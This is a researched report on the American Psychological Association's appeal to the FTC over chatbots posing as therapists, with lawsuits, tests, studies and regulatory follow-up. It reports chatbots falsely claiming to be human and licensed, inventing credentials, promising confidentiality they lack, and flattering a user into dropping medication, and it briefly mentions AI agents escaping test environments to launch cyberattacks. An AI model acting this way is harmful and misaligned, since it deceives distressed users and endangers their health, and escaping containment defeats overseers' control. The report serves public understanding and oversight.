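# The American Psychological Association's appeal to the FTC over chatbots posing as therapists

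## What the APA told the FTC, and the two lawsuits behind it

In December 2024 Arthur C. Evans Jr., chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the association's behalf, asking it to investigate chatbots that present themselves as psychologists and therapists. He relied mainly on two lawsuits that parents had brought against the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users create and talk to fictional AI characters. The letter became public on 10 January 2025, when the news site Mashable, which had reviewed it, published *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Evans made the case again to an FTC panel in February 2025. A New York Times article reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) gives the fullest account of his argument there.

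The APA is the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States, with more than 173,000 members and affiliates by its own count, according to Wright (2025), the testimony that Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, gave to a House subcommittee. (The American Psychiatric Association, which shares its initials, is a separate body for physicians.) The APA has no authority over technology companies, but the FTC enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an FTC inquiry can force companies to hand over internal data or lead to a lawsuit. A footnote in Wright (2025) dates the appeal to July 2024, which looks like a mistake, since the lawsuits Evans relied on date from October and December of that year.

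Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Any user can make a character by giving it a name and a description. Other users can then chat with it, and the company's language model writes the replies. In its own complaint about therapy chatbots, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) stressed that creators do not control how the model works, need no medical training and do not have to supply any meaningful information about how the character should answer. A "Psychologist" on Character.AI may therefore be only a label that a user gave to a general-purpose text generator.

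Wright put the number of chats with a single "psychologist" character at more than 4.9 million. That figure counts chats, not people, and does not separate users who wanted help from those who were playing. The company knew that some people used its characters as therapists. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer described hearing from customers who felt they were "talking to a video game character who is now my new therapist".

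### The argument of the letter

Evans based his letter on a comparison between chatbots and people. Characters on the app tell users that they are human and hold professional qualifications. If a person did this in Texas, where the later of the two lawsuits began, the state could take legal action to stop them. State law reserves the title "psychologist" for people with a licence. According to the families' lawyers in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the state's psychology board also counts the use of "psychotherapist" or "counselor" without a licence as unlicensed activity.

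This comparison has a gap because licensing laws are written for people who practise, and a chatbot cannot apply for a licence or lose one. Someone would have to decide whether a company "uses" a title when a customer types it into a name field and the model then responds in that role. Wright, speaking to Mashable, treated this as a question of what the law ought to be, and argued that the rule that binds people should also apply to algorithms.

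Evans then listed three protections that users of such apps lack, according to Harris (2025), a commentary that quotes the letter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not cleared the chatbots. HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, does not cover them. And nobody requires their makers to show that they work or are safe. None of this is an offence in itself, and most characters on an entertainment app do not need FDA clearance. The list matters when a chatbot claims to be licensed, because someone who believes that a licensed psychologist is typing will assume that the usual protections apply.

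Confidentiality is the clearest example. In November 2024, the families' lawyers tested a Character.AI character called "Psychotherapist", which replied that "everything you share with me in our sessions will remain confidential". They attached the transcript to their complaint. The Consumer Federation of America found that the app offers no confidentiality.

Evans took all this to the FTC because, he wrote, misrepresentations of this kind seemed to "fit squarely within the mission of the FTC to protect against deceptive practices". This was a sensible choice, because whether a licensing statute covers software matters much less when the question is whether a business misleads its customers about something they care about.

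It leaves open whether the misleading is done by the user who named the character or by the company whose model produced the sentence about a degree. The lawyers in both suits insisted that it was the company. A federal statute, usually known as Section 230, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers pleaded that Character.AI was itself the provider of the content.

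Apart from his objection to false credentials, Evans told the FTC panel that the bots encouraged users' beliefs instead of challenging them, even when those beliefs became dangerous. He called the algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", and said that a human therapist who gave such answers could lose their licence or face civil or criminal liability. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Older therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa followed rules and scripts that mental health professionals had developed, often taking users through structured exercises. Newer chatbots generate each answer afresh, and often mirror and amplify what users tell them.

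False credentials and sycophancy are separate problems, since a chatbot could still flatter its users after its company stopped calling it a psychologist. Sycophancy is also harder to fit under a law against deception, because a bot that agrees with everything need not state anything false. Evans linked the two. He feared that people "will misunderstand what good psychological care is", taking agreement for treatment. He also thought the danger was new, saying that ten years earlier it might have been obvious that the other party was not a person.

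Evans formally asked the FTC only to investigate deceptive practices, but by any chatbot platform, not just Character.AI. Wright said the APA also wanted companies to stop using legally protected terms like "psychologist" and to introduce robust age verification. She also called for quick research into how teenagers fare with these products. There was little evidence on this, and Mashable noted that no research had yet established which risk factors make harm to a teenager more likely.

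The APA does not oppose mental health chatbots in principle. Wright told Mashable that the task was to get people "access to the right products", and she testified to Congress that therapeutic chatbots could reach people who might otherwise get no care, though she thought they worked best alongside a professional. Readers may be a little sceptical of the APA's position, since it represents people who earn their living under the title it wants to protect. S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur in Utah, told the New York Times that it would be a mistake to let regulation dampen innovation when the country is so short of providers. His argument supports building chatbots that help, but it is no reason to let them claim a licence, and Hatch too thought they still needed human supervision.

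The FTC said little at first. A spokesperson confirmed to Mashable that at least one commissioner had received the letter, and another spokesperson declined to comment after the February presentation.

### The two complaints

Nearly everything Evans told the FTC about actual teenagers came from two complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and why the law entitles them to a remedy, before the other side has answered and before a judge or jury has weighed any evidence. In both complaints, the plaintiffs make many allegations "on information and belief", which means they think the allegations are true but cannot yet document them.

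Screenshots are better evidence than the prose around them. If genuine, a screenshot shows that certain words appeared on a screen, but not whether the reader believed them or what they led to. Users of this app can also edit a character's replies, which then carry an "edited" label. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the Texas families' lawyers said nobody had edited any of the chat logs they cited. The Florida lawyers acknowledged that the label appears on some of the chats they had recovered, and that they could not tell what the original replies had been.

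Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit in Florida on 22 October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of using Character.AI. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) were the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product, that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, and that it had broken Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

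Garcia said that her son had interacted before his death with a chatbot that falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, she described a chatbot that had presented itself as both a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (Garcia, 2025). Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups representing her, announced the suit in a press release that put the supposed licensed therapist first in its list of what the evidence showed.

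The therapist chatbot has a much smaller place in the lawsuit. According to his mother's complaint, most of Sewell's conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the complaint's account of his last months is mainly about his attachment to one of them. Her lawyers listed "the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy" as one of six dangers under defective design, along with sexual exploitation and chatbots that insist they are real people. Sewell also had a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and advised less time on social media. According to the complaint, that therapist did not know about Character.AI.

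The New York Times summarised the case by writing that the boy died after interacting with a character claiming to be a licensed therapist. This follows Garcia's account, but the word "after" could easily lead a reader to think that the false therapist was the centre of her case.

The Texas suit followed on 9 December 2024, and the APA sent its letter later that month. Two families brought the suit on behalf of a 17-year-old boy known as J.F. and an 11-year-old girl known as B.R. The allegations about B.R. mainly concern sexualised conversations. J.F., whom the lawsuit describes as having "high-functioning autism", had clashed with his parents over screen time limits and had grown hostile and violent towards them. During that period he confided in a character that presented itself as a psychologist. It replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you", and asked whether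 he felt it was too late to get those experiences back.

This understandably alarmed psychologists. A clinician might acknowledge a teenager's anger, but would be unlikely to tell him, based only on his account, that his parents had taken his childhood. The evidence for the exchange is a single screenshot. The section of the complaint accusing Character.AI of practising psychotherapy on J.F. without a licence is two short paragraphs long, and the lawyers conceded that they had no access to the full record of his conversations. They also said that other characters did as much or more to turn him against his family.

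The APA later blurred this distinction. In her written summary for Congress, Wright described a single "psychologist" chatbot that had millions of chats and had seemed to endorse one user's thoughts of violence. She was referring to a message to J.F. that expressed some understanding of why children kill their parents. In the complaint, the lawyers included that message in separate allegations about incitement to violence and did not attribute it to the psychologist character. They also did not claim that J.F.'s psychologist was the character with millions of chats. The message is disturbing whichever character sent it, but it is evidence about Character.AI's model in general and does not strengthen the case against chatbots posing as therapists.

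The Texas lawyers' own tests gave better evidence about credentials than J.F.'s screenshot. When they asked the "Psychotherapist" character whether it was a real psychotherapist, it said yes, claimed a master's degree from a school in Copenhagen and 14 years of practice, and offered to treat a user in Texas online. In an earlier test, in August 2024, they opened an account as a 13-year-old, and the app's recommendations included a character called "Mental Health Helper". When asked whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The lawyers were building a case and chose their questions accordingly, but a wary user might ask the same questions, and the answers were false.

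The Texas lawyers also put more emphasis on licensing laws than Garcia's had. Both suits claimed negligence per se, under which breaking a protective statute counts as negligence without further proof of carelessness. Garcia's lawyers applied it to laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. The Texas lawyers added laws against providing mental health services without a licence. This argument was very close to the comparison Evans drew for the FTC no more than a few weeks later.

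### Character.AI's answer, and how the suits ended

When Mashable gave Character.AI a copy of the APA's letter, a spokesperson pointed to the company's disclaimers. The spokesperson said that "Characters are not real people" and that every chat had a recently updated notice to treat what a character said as fiction. Characters with "psychologist", "therapist", "doctor" or a similar term in their names had an additional warning not to rely on them for any type of professional advice. The company also said that a pop-up directed users to a suicide prevention line when content referred to suicide or self-harm, and that more than 80% of its users were adults.

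Most of this notice was new. An older one, which the Texas lawyers reproduced, read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small type. The company updated its general disclaimer after Garcia filed her suit, Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, an article for the news site Futurism. So the revised notice doesn't show what Sewell Setzer saw, but it is relevant to the APA's request about what the FTC should do next.

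Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project and a lawyer for the families, replied that disclaimers could not break the illusion of a human connection, especially for vulnerable or naive users. When the conversation contradicts the disclaimer, she said, it is very difficult "to know who's telling the truth". Dupré found such a contradiction when she tried a popular "therapist" character in January 2025. Wright also objected that platforms state in their terms of service that they do not provide mental health care, yet host characters that advertise mental health training, and that consumers cannot be expected to sort out which to believe.

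Jain and Wright have the stronger argument, at least on false credentials. A notice that a character is fictional works well when the character is a dragon or a dead emperor, because nothing in the chat is likely to make the user doubt it. It works less well when the user asks whether they are talking to a person and the chatbot replies yes. The company could have tried to stop its model from giving that reply, but the spokesperson's answer to the APA dealt only with the notices. Neither lawsuit could establish how many users the false reply fools.

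The Florida case produced one important ruling in May 2025, when the judge refused to dismiss Garcia's suit. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred it, but the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of a language model is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises her constitutional analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not confirm anything about the chats, the false therapist or the cause of Sewell's death.

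In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the families before trial, and the courts later dismissed the suits without a finding of liability. No judge or jury decided whether a character's claim to be a psychologist had misled or harmed either boy.

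## What tests, experiments and surveys show about therapist chatbots

Both lawsuits ended without a trial, so the evidence on Evans's claims comes from outside the courts. Reporters and consumer groups talked to therapist characters and published the replies, and researchers compared language models with human therapists. Their work supports his claim that the bots pass themselves off as licensed people. The evidence is much less clear on how the bots' answers compare with a clinician's, or how many users mistake them for clinicians.

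### Do the bots claim to be licensed humans?

Therapist chatbots can claim to be licensed humans with little prompting. The "therapist" character that Dupré tried in January 2025 claimed to have a licence and a Harvard degree. When she asked whether it was a real person, it replied, "Haha yes a human", and then denied being an AI chatbot. Its profile showed more than a million chats.

In April 2025 Samantha Cole, a reporter for 404 Media, got similar answers from a character on AI Studio, Meta's tool for making chatbots. After Cole told it that she was severely depressed, the character claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate from a programme accredited by the American Psychological Association, and gave her a licence number to look up.

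Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) contains the largest set of examples and also quotes Cole's exchange. The federation and 21 other groups sent this complaint in June 2025 to the FTC and to the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state. One of the groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, represented Megan Garcia, so the complaint is a work of advocacy.

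Meta's most popular therapy character gave a tester licence details for Washington DC, New York and Maryland, then for 33 more places, along with a "secure link" to a web page that did not exist. It also claimed that HIPAA, the health privacy law, protected the conversation. Character.AI's most popular therapy character claimed two counselling credentials, but when the tester asked for a licence number, it answered that its code of ethics forbade sharing one.

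According to its greeting, the Character.AI bot had worked in therapy since 1999. Garcia gave the same year when describing the chatbot her son had used, so the two may have been the same character. A greeting is one of the few things a character's creator writes, so a user probably invented the 1999 claim, and Character.AI could reasonably say that it did not write it.

It would have more trouble explaining another of the federation's tests. The testers made their own "Trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot still claimed to have a North Carolina licence and made up a number, which matched nobody on the state's register of social workers. The false credential came from the company's model and contradicted the creator's description. The tester did prompt the claim by saying how glad they were to have found a licensed therapist. But a real user who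 misread the profile might say the same thing, and the model confirmed the mistake.

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested Character.AI again after it barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The five characters tested, four therapists and a psychiatrist, were the most used of their kind and ran on PipSqueak, the default model. One researcher held a single conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each. One character falsely claimed to have a licence. All five promised confidentiality when asked, although the company's terms let it use and share what people type.

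One in five is not an estimate of how often this happens. Hengesbach and Winters mainly wanted to see how the characters would handle a patient who was unhappy with their medication. The other testers were looking for false credentials, usually on popular characters, and asked about them directly. All the testers knew they were talking to software, so we can't tell from the transcripts whether an ordinary user would believe the claim or be harmed by it.

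Still, the same kind of false claim appeared on two companies' products over about a year, despite Character.AI's warnings. The companies could probably prevent many of these claims. The federation reported that ChatGPT did not claim a licence or promise confidentiality, and that Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler.

### Are their answers worse than a clinician's?

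Evans also complained about sycophancy, which comes partly from how companies train chatbots. A model learns partly from people's judgements of its answers. Hengesbach and Winters explain that people tend to rate flattering answers as better and more trustworthy, sometimes at the expense of the truth, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave sycophancy uncorrected if agreeable chatbots keep people chatting.

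There is no universal off switch, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the Government Accountability Office, which does research and audits for Congress. Companies have to adjust training rewards, the standing instructions that steer a model, and other settings, and users have to change their own settings or prompts.

Hengesbach and Winters' test illustrates how sycophancy can affect a long conversation. Their invented patient was an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked the antidepressant Prozac and had lost faith in their psychiatrist. When the patient first mentioned stopping the drug, at the 48th message, the most popular therapist character asked about side effects and whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later, it praised the patient's bravery, and it later supplied a schedule for cutting the dose. When the patient objected that the psychiatrist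 thought the drug was helping, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

The psychiatrist character gave cautious advice for much longer and did not support stopping the medication until about the 150th message. A tester who asked either character about the medication only once would have recorded a sensible answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

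This is alarming, but it comes from one tester who kept returning to the subject, and no human therapist saw the same patient. Controlled studies allow a proper comparison, and two from 2025 seem at first to disagree.

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from ChatGPT 4.0 and 13 experts, most of them clinical psychologists, to 18 written scenes from couples therapy. The lead author is the same S. Gabe Hatch who warned against letting regulation dampen innovation. In a *Correction* (2025), the team disclosed that he owns a business that offers therapy, though the business did not fund the study.

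The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT and knew the terms of the contest. ChatGPT's prompt listed qualities to aim for, such as empathy and cultural competence. The experts voted for the best of one another's answers, and the research team picked the best of ChatGPT's. Then 830 members of the public each read one answer per scene, chosen at random from these two. They guessed who had written it and scored it on five statements, for example that it was something a good therapist would say.

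ChatGPT's answers scored higher than the therapists', averaging 27.7 against 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. Raters recognised the therapists' answers 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time, little better than chance. ChatGPT's answers were nearly twice as long, which may have raised their scores. When the researchers scored the answers with software and adjusted for length and word types, ChatGPT's lead on empathy was no longer reliable.

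More important for the APA's case, people rated answers they thought a therapist had written about 5.7 points higher than answers they attributed to ChatGPT. That is more than three times the gap between answers therapists actually wrote and those ChatGPT wrote. It suggests that a false claim to be a therapist could make people value the same words more highly, as Evans feared. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and had let people guess who wrote each answer. Some may have liked an answer first and then assumed that a human wrote it.

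Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, looked at situations in which a bad answer could be dangerous. They wrote ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. They used clinical guidelines to decide what a reply to each message had to do or avoid. For instance, if someone writes that they are dead, the reply should tell them that they are probably alive.

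Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with a prompt that summarised good clinical practice. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time.

Commercial therapy bots did worse, at around 50%. Noni, the only bot in the test from a platform dedicated to therapy, scored lowest, at about 40%. These percentages are rough because each bot answered only ten messages. One clearly bad answer came from a "Therapist" on Character.AI, which listed tall bridges in New York when a user who had just lost a job asked about them.

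Moore and colleagues also tested the models for stigma. They described people with depression, alcohol dependence or schizophrenia and asked, for example, whether the model would be willing to work closely with them. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, while no model did so for a person with everyday troubles. The experiment with the ten messages is better evidence about therapy because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model's survey answers may not match how it treats a user in conversation.

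The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Hatch's raters, most of whom had never been to couples therapy, judged single answers to scenes that apparently involved no emergency. They mostly scored whether an answer seemed understanding and suitable, but an understanding answer can still be wrong. Noni responded to the person who believed they were dead with sympathy about their "difficult feelings after passing away", which a rater might well call caring. Mitch Prinstein, an adviser to the APA, gave the clinical view in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, saying that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction".

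Neither study followed patients to see whether they got better. Moore and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial that had done so with a language model acting as a therapist. In that trial, from 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot they had trained on selected mental health dialogues. Over four weeks, Therabot reduced symptoms of a few common conditions more than being on a waiting list did.

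The Therabot trial is evidence that a therapy chatbot can help people. But it compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a therapist, so it can't show that Therabot is as good as one. The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and used a second model to detect crises. Clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent, whereas no clinician oversees a "Psychologist" that a user made on Character.AI.

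Chatbots built for the purpose can also give bad advice. The National Eating Disorders Association suspended Tessa, its chatbot, in 2023 after the chatbot offered users weight loss tips, according to The Salt Lake Tribune.

The models in these experiments are now old, and there is less detail on newer ones. Researchers at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media spent four months testing chatbots including ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. They concluded that teenagers should not use them for mental health advice or emotional support (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). In an interview for Marketplace's *Why teens shouldn't talk to AI chatbots about mental health* (2025), the psychiatrist Darja Djordjevic, who worked on the tests, named sycophancy as the main risk.

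More recently, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress, so some of the failures that Moore and colleagues found may be out of date. But noticing a crisis is only part of a therapist's job, and the paper also reported that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to help.

Long-term effects are even harder to judge. In a report for Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) noted that much of what is known about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from chatbot companies, and suggested that Congress fund longer studies.

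### How many people are exposed?

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. That matches a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people in this age group by the research organisation RAND, in which 19.2% said they had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026) notes that RAND did not separate chatbots designed for therapy from general-purpose ones.

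An earlier survey involving RAND put the share at about one in eight, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Use may well be growing, though two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

Estimates for the wider population vary a lot. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* gives 22% for adults, but in a George Mason University survey that Scientific American cites, 54% of people across age groups said they used AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs. Some of this difference must come from what each survey asked. Asking a chatbot how to unwind after work could count as managing stress, but few people would call it seeking mental health advice.

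Many users are satisfied with the support they get. Moore and colleagues describe a survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition. Almost half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful. Nine per cent had received answers that were dismissive, wrong or offensive. Satisfaction is weak evidence of good treatment, for the same reason that Hatch's ratings are.

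The APA also surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). In the survey, 77% said their patients were using AI, and 35% had patients who used it as an extra therapist. Among psychologists whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship, more than a third saw some dependency on it. Fifteen percent also reported delusional thinking associated with AI use.

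These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one dependent patient out of fifty counts the same as one with twenty. The survey also covers only people who already have a therapist, so it misses anyone who uses a chatbot because they cannot get one. The headline of the American Psychological Association's news release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, is stronger than the findings support, since the text below it describes patients who appear to be supplementing their professional care. Almost all the psychologists (97%) thought that chatbots could reinforce harmful behaviour. That fear may be justified, but the figure doesn't measure how many cases there have been.

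The counter on each character's profile is the closest thing to a measure of how much people use bots that claim a licence, which were the subject of Evans's letter. Neither GAO's figure nor the APA's survey measures this. The Character.AI therapist that the Consumer Federation tested, which advertised itself as licensed, had passed 46 million interactions by June 2025. The five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested had 18.6 million between them in January 2026. Like the 4.9 million chats that Wright cited, these totals do not show how many people used the characters. The companies could use their chat logs to find out how many users asked a character whether it was licensed and what it answered.

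## What the FTC and other federal bodies did

Evans had asked the FTC to treat chatbots posing as therapists as a deceptive practice. The FTC defined deception in a policy statement it sent to Congress in October 1983. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about the product (FTC, 1983). The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled.

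### Would a false therapist count as deception?

Suppose a user asks a "Therapist" character whether it is human. It replies that it is a trained human therapist, and a notice below the chat tells users to treat everything the character says as fiction.

It is easy to show that the claim matters. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also counts claims that significantly involve health as material. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a trained therapist has a reason to tell it more and take its advice. Hatch's experiment also suggests that the claim matters, since people gave higher scores to answers they believed a therapist had written.

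The notice is harder to judge, but the FTC's approach favours the APA. In 1983 the FTC wrote that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages or practices." It considers the overall impression, how clear the claim is and how conspicuous the correction is, and it accepts that many reasonable people do not read everything. In this example the claim is a direct answer to a direct question, while the notice stays the same whatever the user asks.

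Still, "may not cure" implies that some notices might. The company could argue that no reasonable user would believe the character. The FTC does not hold businesses liable for every misunderstanding, and it quoted an older decision about the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A user may be making the same kind of mistake if they open an app for talking to fictional characters, read that the characters are not real and still believe the therapist is. But the user in the example had doubts and asked, so it would be odd to call them unreasonable for believing the answer.

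The result could also depend on who the users are. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. Its examples include children and the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures. Distressed people looking for a therapist might be a similar group. The argument is less certain for teenagers, because Character.AI said most of its users were adults and later barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

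The hardest question is who made the claim. In 1983 the FTC had in mind sellers who wrote their own advertisements and employed their own salespeople. Character Technologies could disown credentials that a user typed into a character's greeting, but it would be harder to disown the reply in the example, which no user wrote. No user wrote the false licence claim from the Consumer Federation's "Trauma therapist" either. The model is not a business, so the obvious candidate is the company that built and runs it.

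The FTC could also try to avoid the question of authorship. Its definition of deception covers practices as well as statements, so it could object to a company that keeps offering therapist characters when it knows they claim to be human. Character Technologies could hardly have claimed not to know this after Mashable gave it a copy of the APA's letter.

### The "robot lawyer"

The nearest precedent is the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an online service it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that the service did not live up to the company's claim that it could replace a human lawyer's expertise. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

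DoNotPay settled with the FTC, whose commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025) reported the announcement on 11 February, the same month Evans addressed the FTC panel. The company had to pay $193,000, tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. In its summary of the proposed settlement, the FTC described this ban as covering claims to substitute for any professional service, which would include therapy.

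The FTC acted against DoNotPay for claiming in its own advertising that its chatbot could replace a professional. But Character Technologies told users in its notices that the characters were not real people, and the false claims appeared in the chats. An FTC lawyer would have to argue that a model's output to one user counts as the company's own statement or practice, which the DoNotPay case did not require.

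The therapist case is simpler in another way, because a chatbot's claim to be a licensed human is false whatever testing shows. The dispute with DoNotPay was about how well its product worked, and the company could make its claim again if it gathered the evidence.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

The FTC had said almost nothing in public about the APA's appeal before 11 September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to hand over information about their chatbots. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders, known as 6(b) orders after the section of the FTC Act that allows them.

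The FTC said it wanted to know what the companies had done to evaluate the safety of companion chatbots, to limit their use by children and teenagers, and to tell users and parents about the risks. Some of its questions were close to the APA's concerns. It asked how the companies develop and approve characters, what they tell users about a chatbot's capabilities, and how they enforce their own rules. Full answers from Character Technologies could show how a "Psychologist" character got onto the app and whether anyone at the company checked the character's claims about itself.

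The FTC also asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm before and after releasing a chatbot. Those answers could help explain the chatbots' sycophancy, Evans's other complaint. Another question was how the companies use or share what people tell their chatbots, which is relevant to the promises of confidentiality that testers had received.

The study still differs from what the APA requested. Evans wanted an investigation into deceptive practices, and his concern included adults. The FTC chose to study companion chatbots and their effects on the young, and its announcement did not mention therapists, licences or the APA. The letter may have had some influence, but another likely source for the idea was Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who had already called for a study of companion bots and children's mental health, according to *AI companion bots* (2025),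 a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

Companies have to answer the FTC's questions in a 6(b) study, and the FTC can take them to court if they refuse, but DLA Piper explains that the FTC does not use the answers for law enforcement. What it learns can still influence later cases. In a statement quoted by the firm, Commissioner Mark Meador called chatbots "products like any other" and said that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries showed that a company had broken the law.

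In October 2025, California's two senators, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, urged the FTC to broaden its review. Their letter listed seven subjects, including crisis protocols, sexual exploitation and the marketing of chatbots to young people as companions, but it too left out chatbots posing as professionals (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025).

Such studies usually end in a staff report, which often takes years. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published one on companion chatbots or brought a case over a chatbot's claim to be a therapist, though neither point is certain. The FTC does not normally announce its investigations, so it could be looking into such claims.

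### The wider investigation of 2026

The FTC's announcements about AI in 2026 were mainly about other things. In July it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) presented the request as a matter of political bias.

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

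Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Unlike 6(b) orders, these are used to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make leading AI executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more.

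This investigation is not known to cover chatbots' claims to be therapists. The FTC is looking at possible breaches of consumer protection law in general, so the marketing materials it requested could include something about mental health. But Character Technologies is not one of the two companies known to have received subpoenas, and in the Consumer Federation's tests OpenAI's ChatGPT did not claim to have a licence.

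Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) noted that families had sued it. The company still had 12 million monthly users, whose chats might go to a buyer.

This led another federal body to look at what the chatbots had promised. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's office for bankruptcy trustees asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Its filing quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. The office contrasted these statements with the company's privacy policy, which it called ambiguous and which suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories.

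State attorneys general raised the same problem in November. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reported that they quoted a therapist character that had promised a tester that anything the tester shared would stay "just between you and me". The auction of Character.AI's assets, including its models and users' conversations, was due on 1 December.

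The bankruptcy shows why a false promise of confidentiality matters even if the advice is harmless. A user may have told a "therapist" things they would never have typed into an app whose owner could sell the data. The trustees' office was trying to protect that data in a sale, but it did not ask the court to decide whether the promise had been deceptive.

### Appeals to Congress and the FDA

Besides appealing to the FTC, the APA urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous products, to investigate. In September 2025, Wright testified for the APA before a House health subcommittee. She asked for a federal ban on presenting AI as a licensed professional, independent checks of chatbots' health claims, and clear rules on who is accountable when their advice does harm.

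Mitchell Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, made a similar request to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), he asked Congress to outlaw chatbots that pose as psychologists, doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals, or invent credentials.

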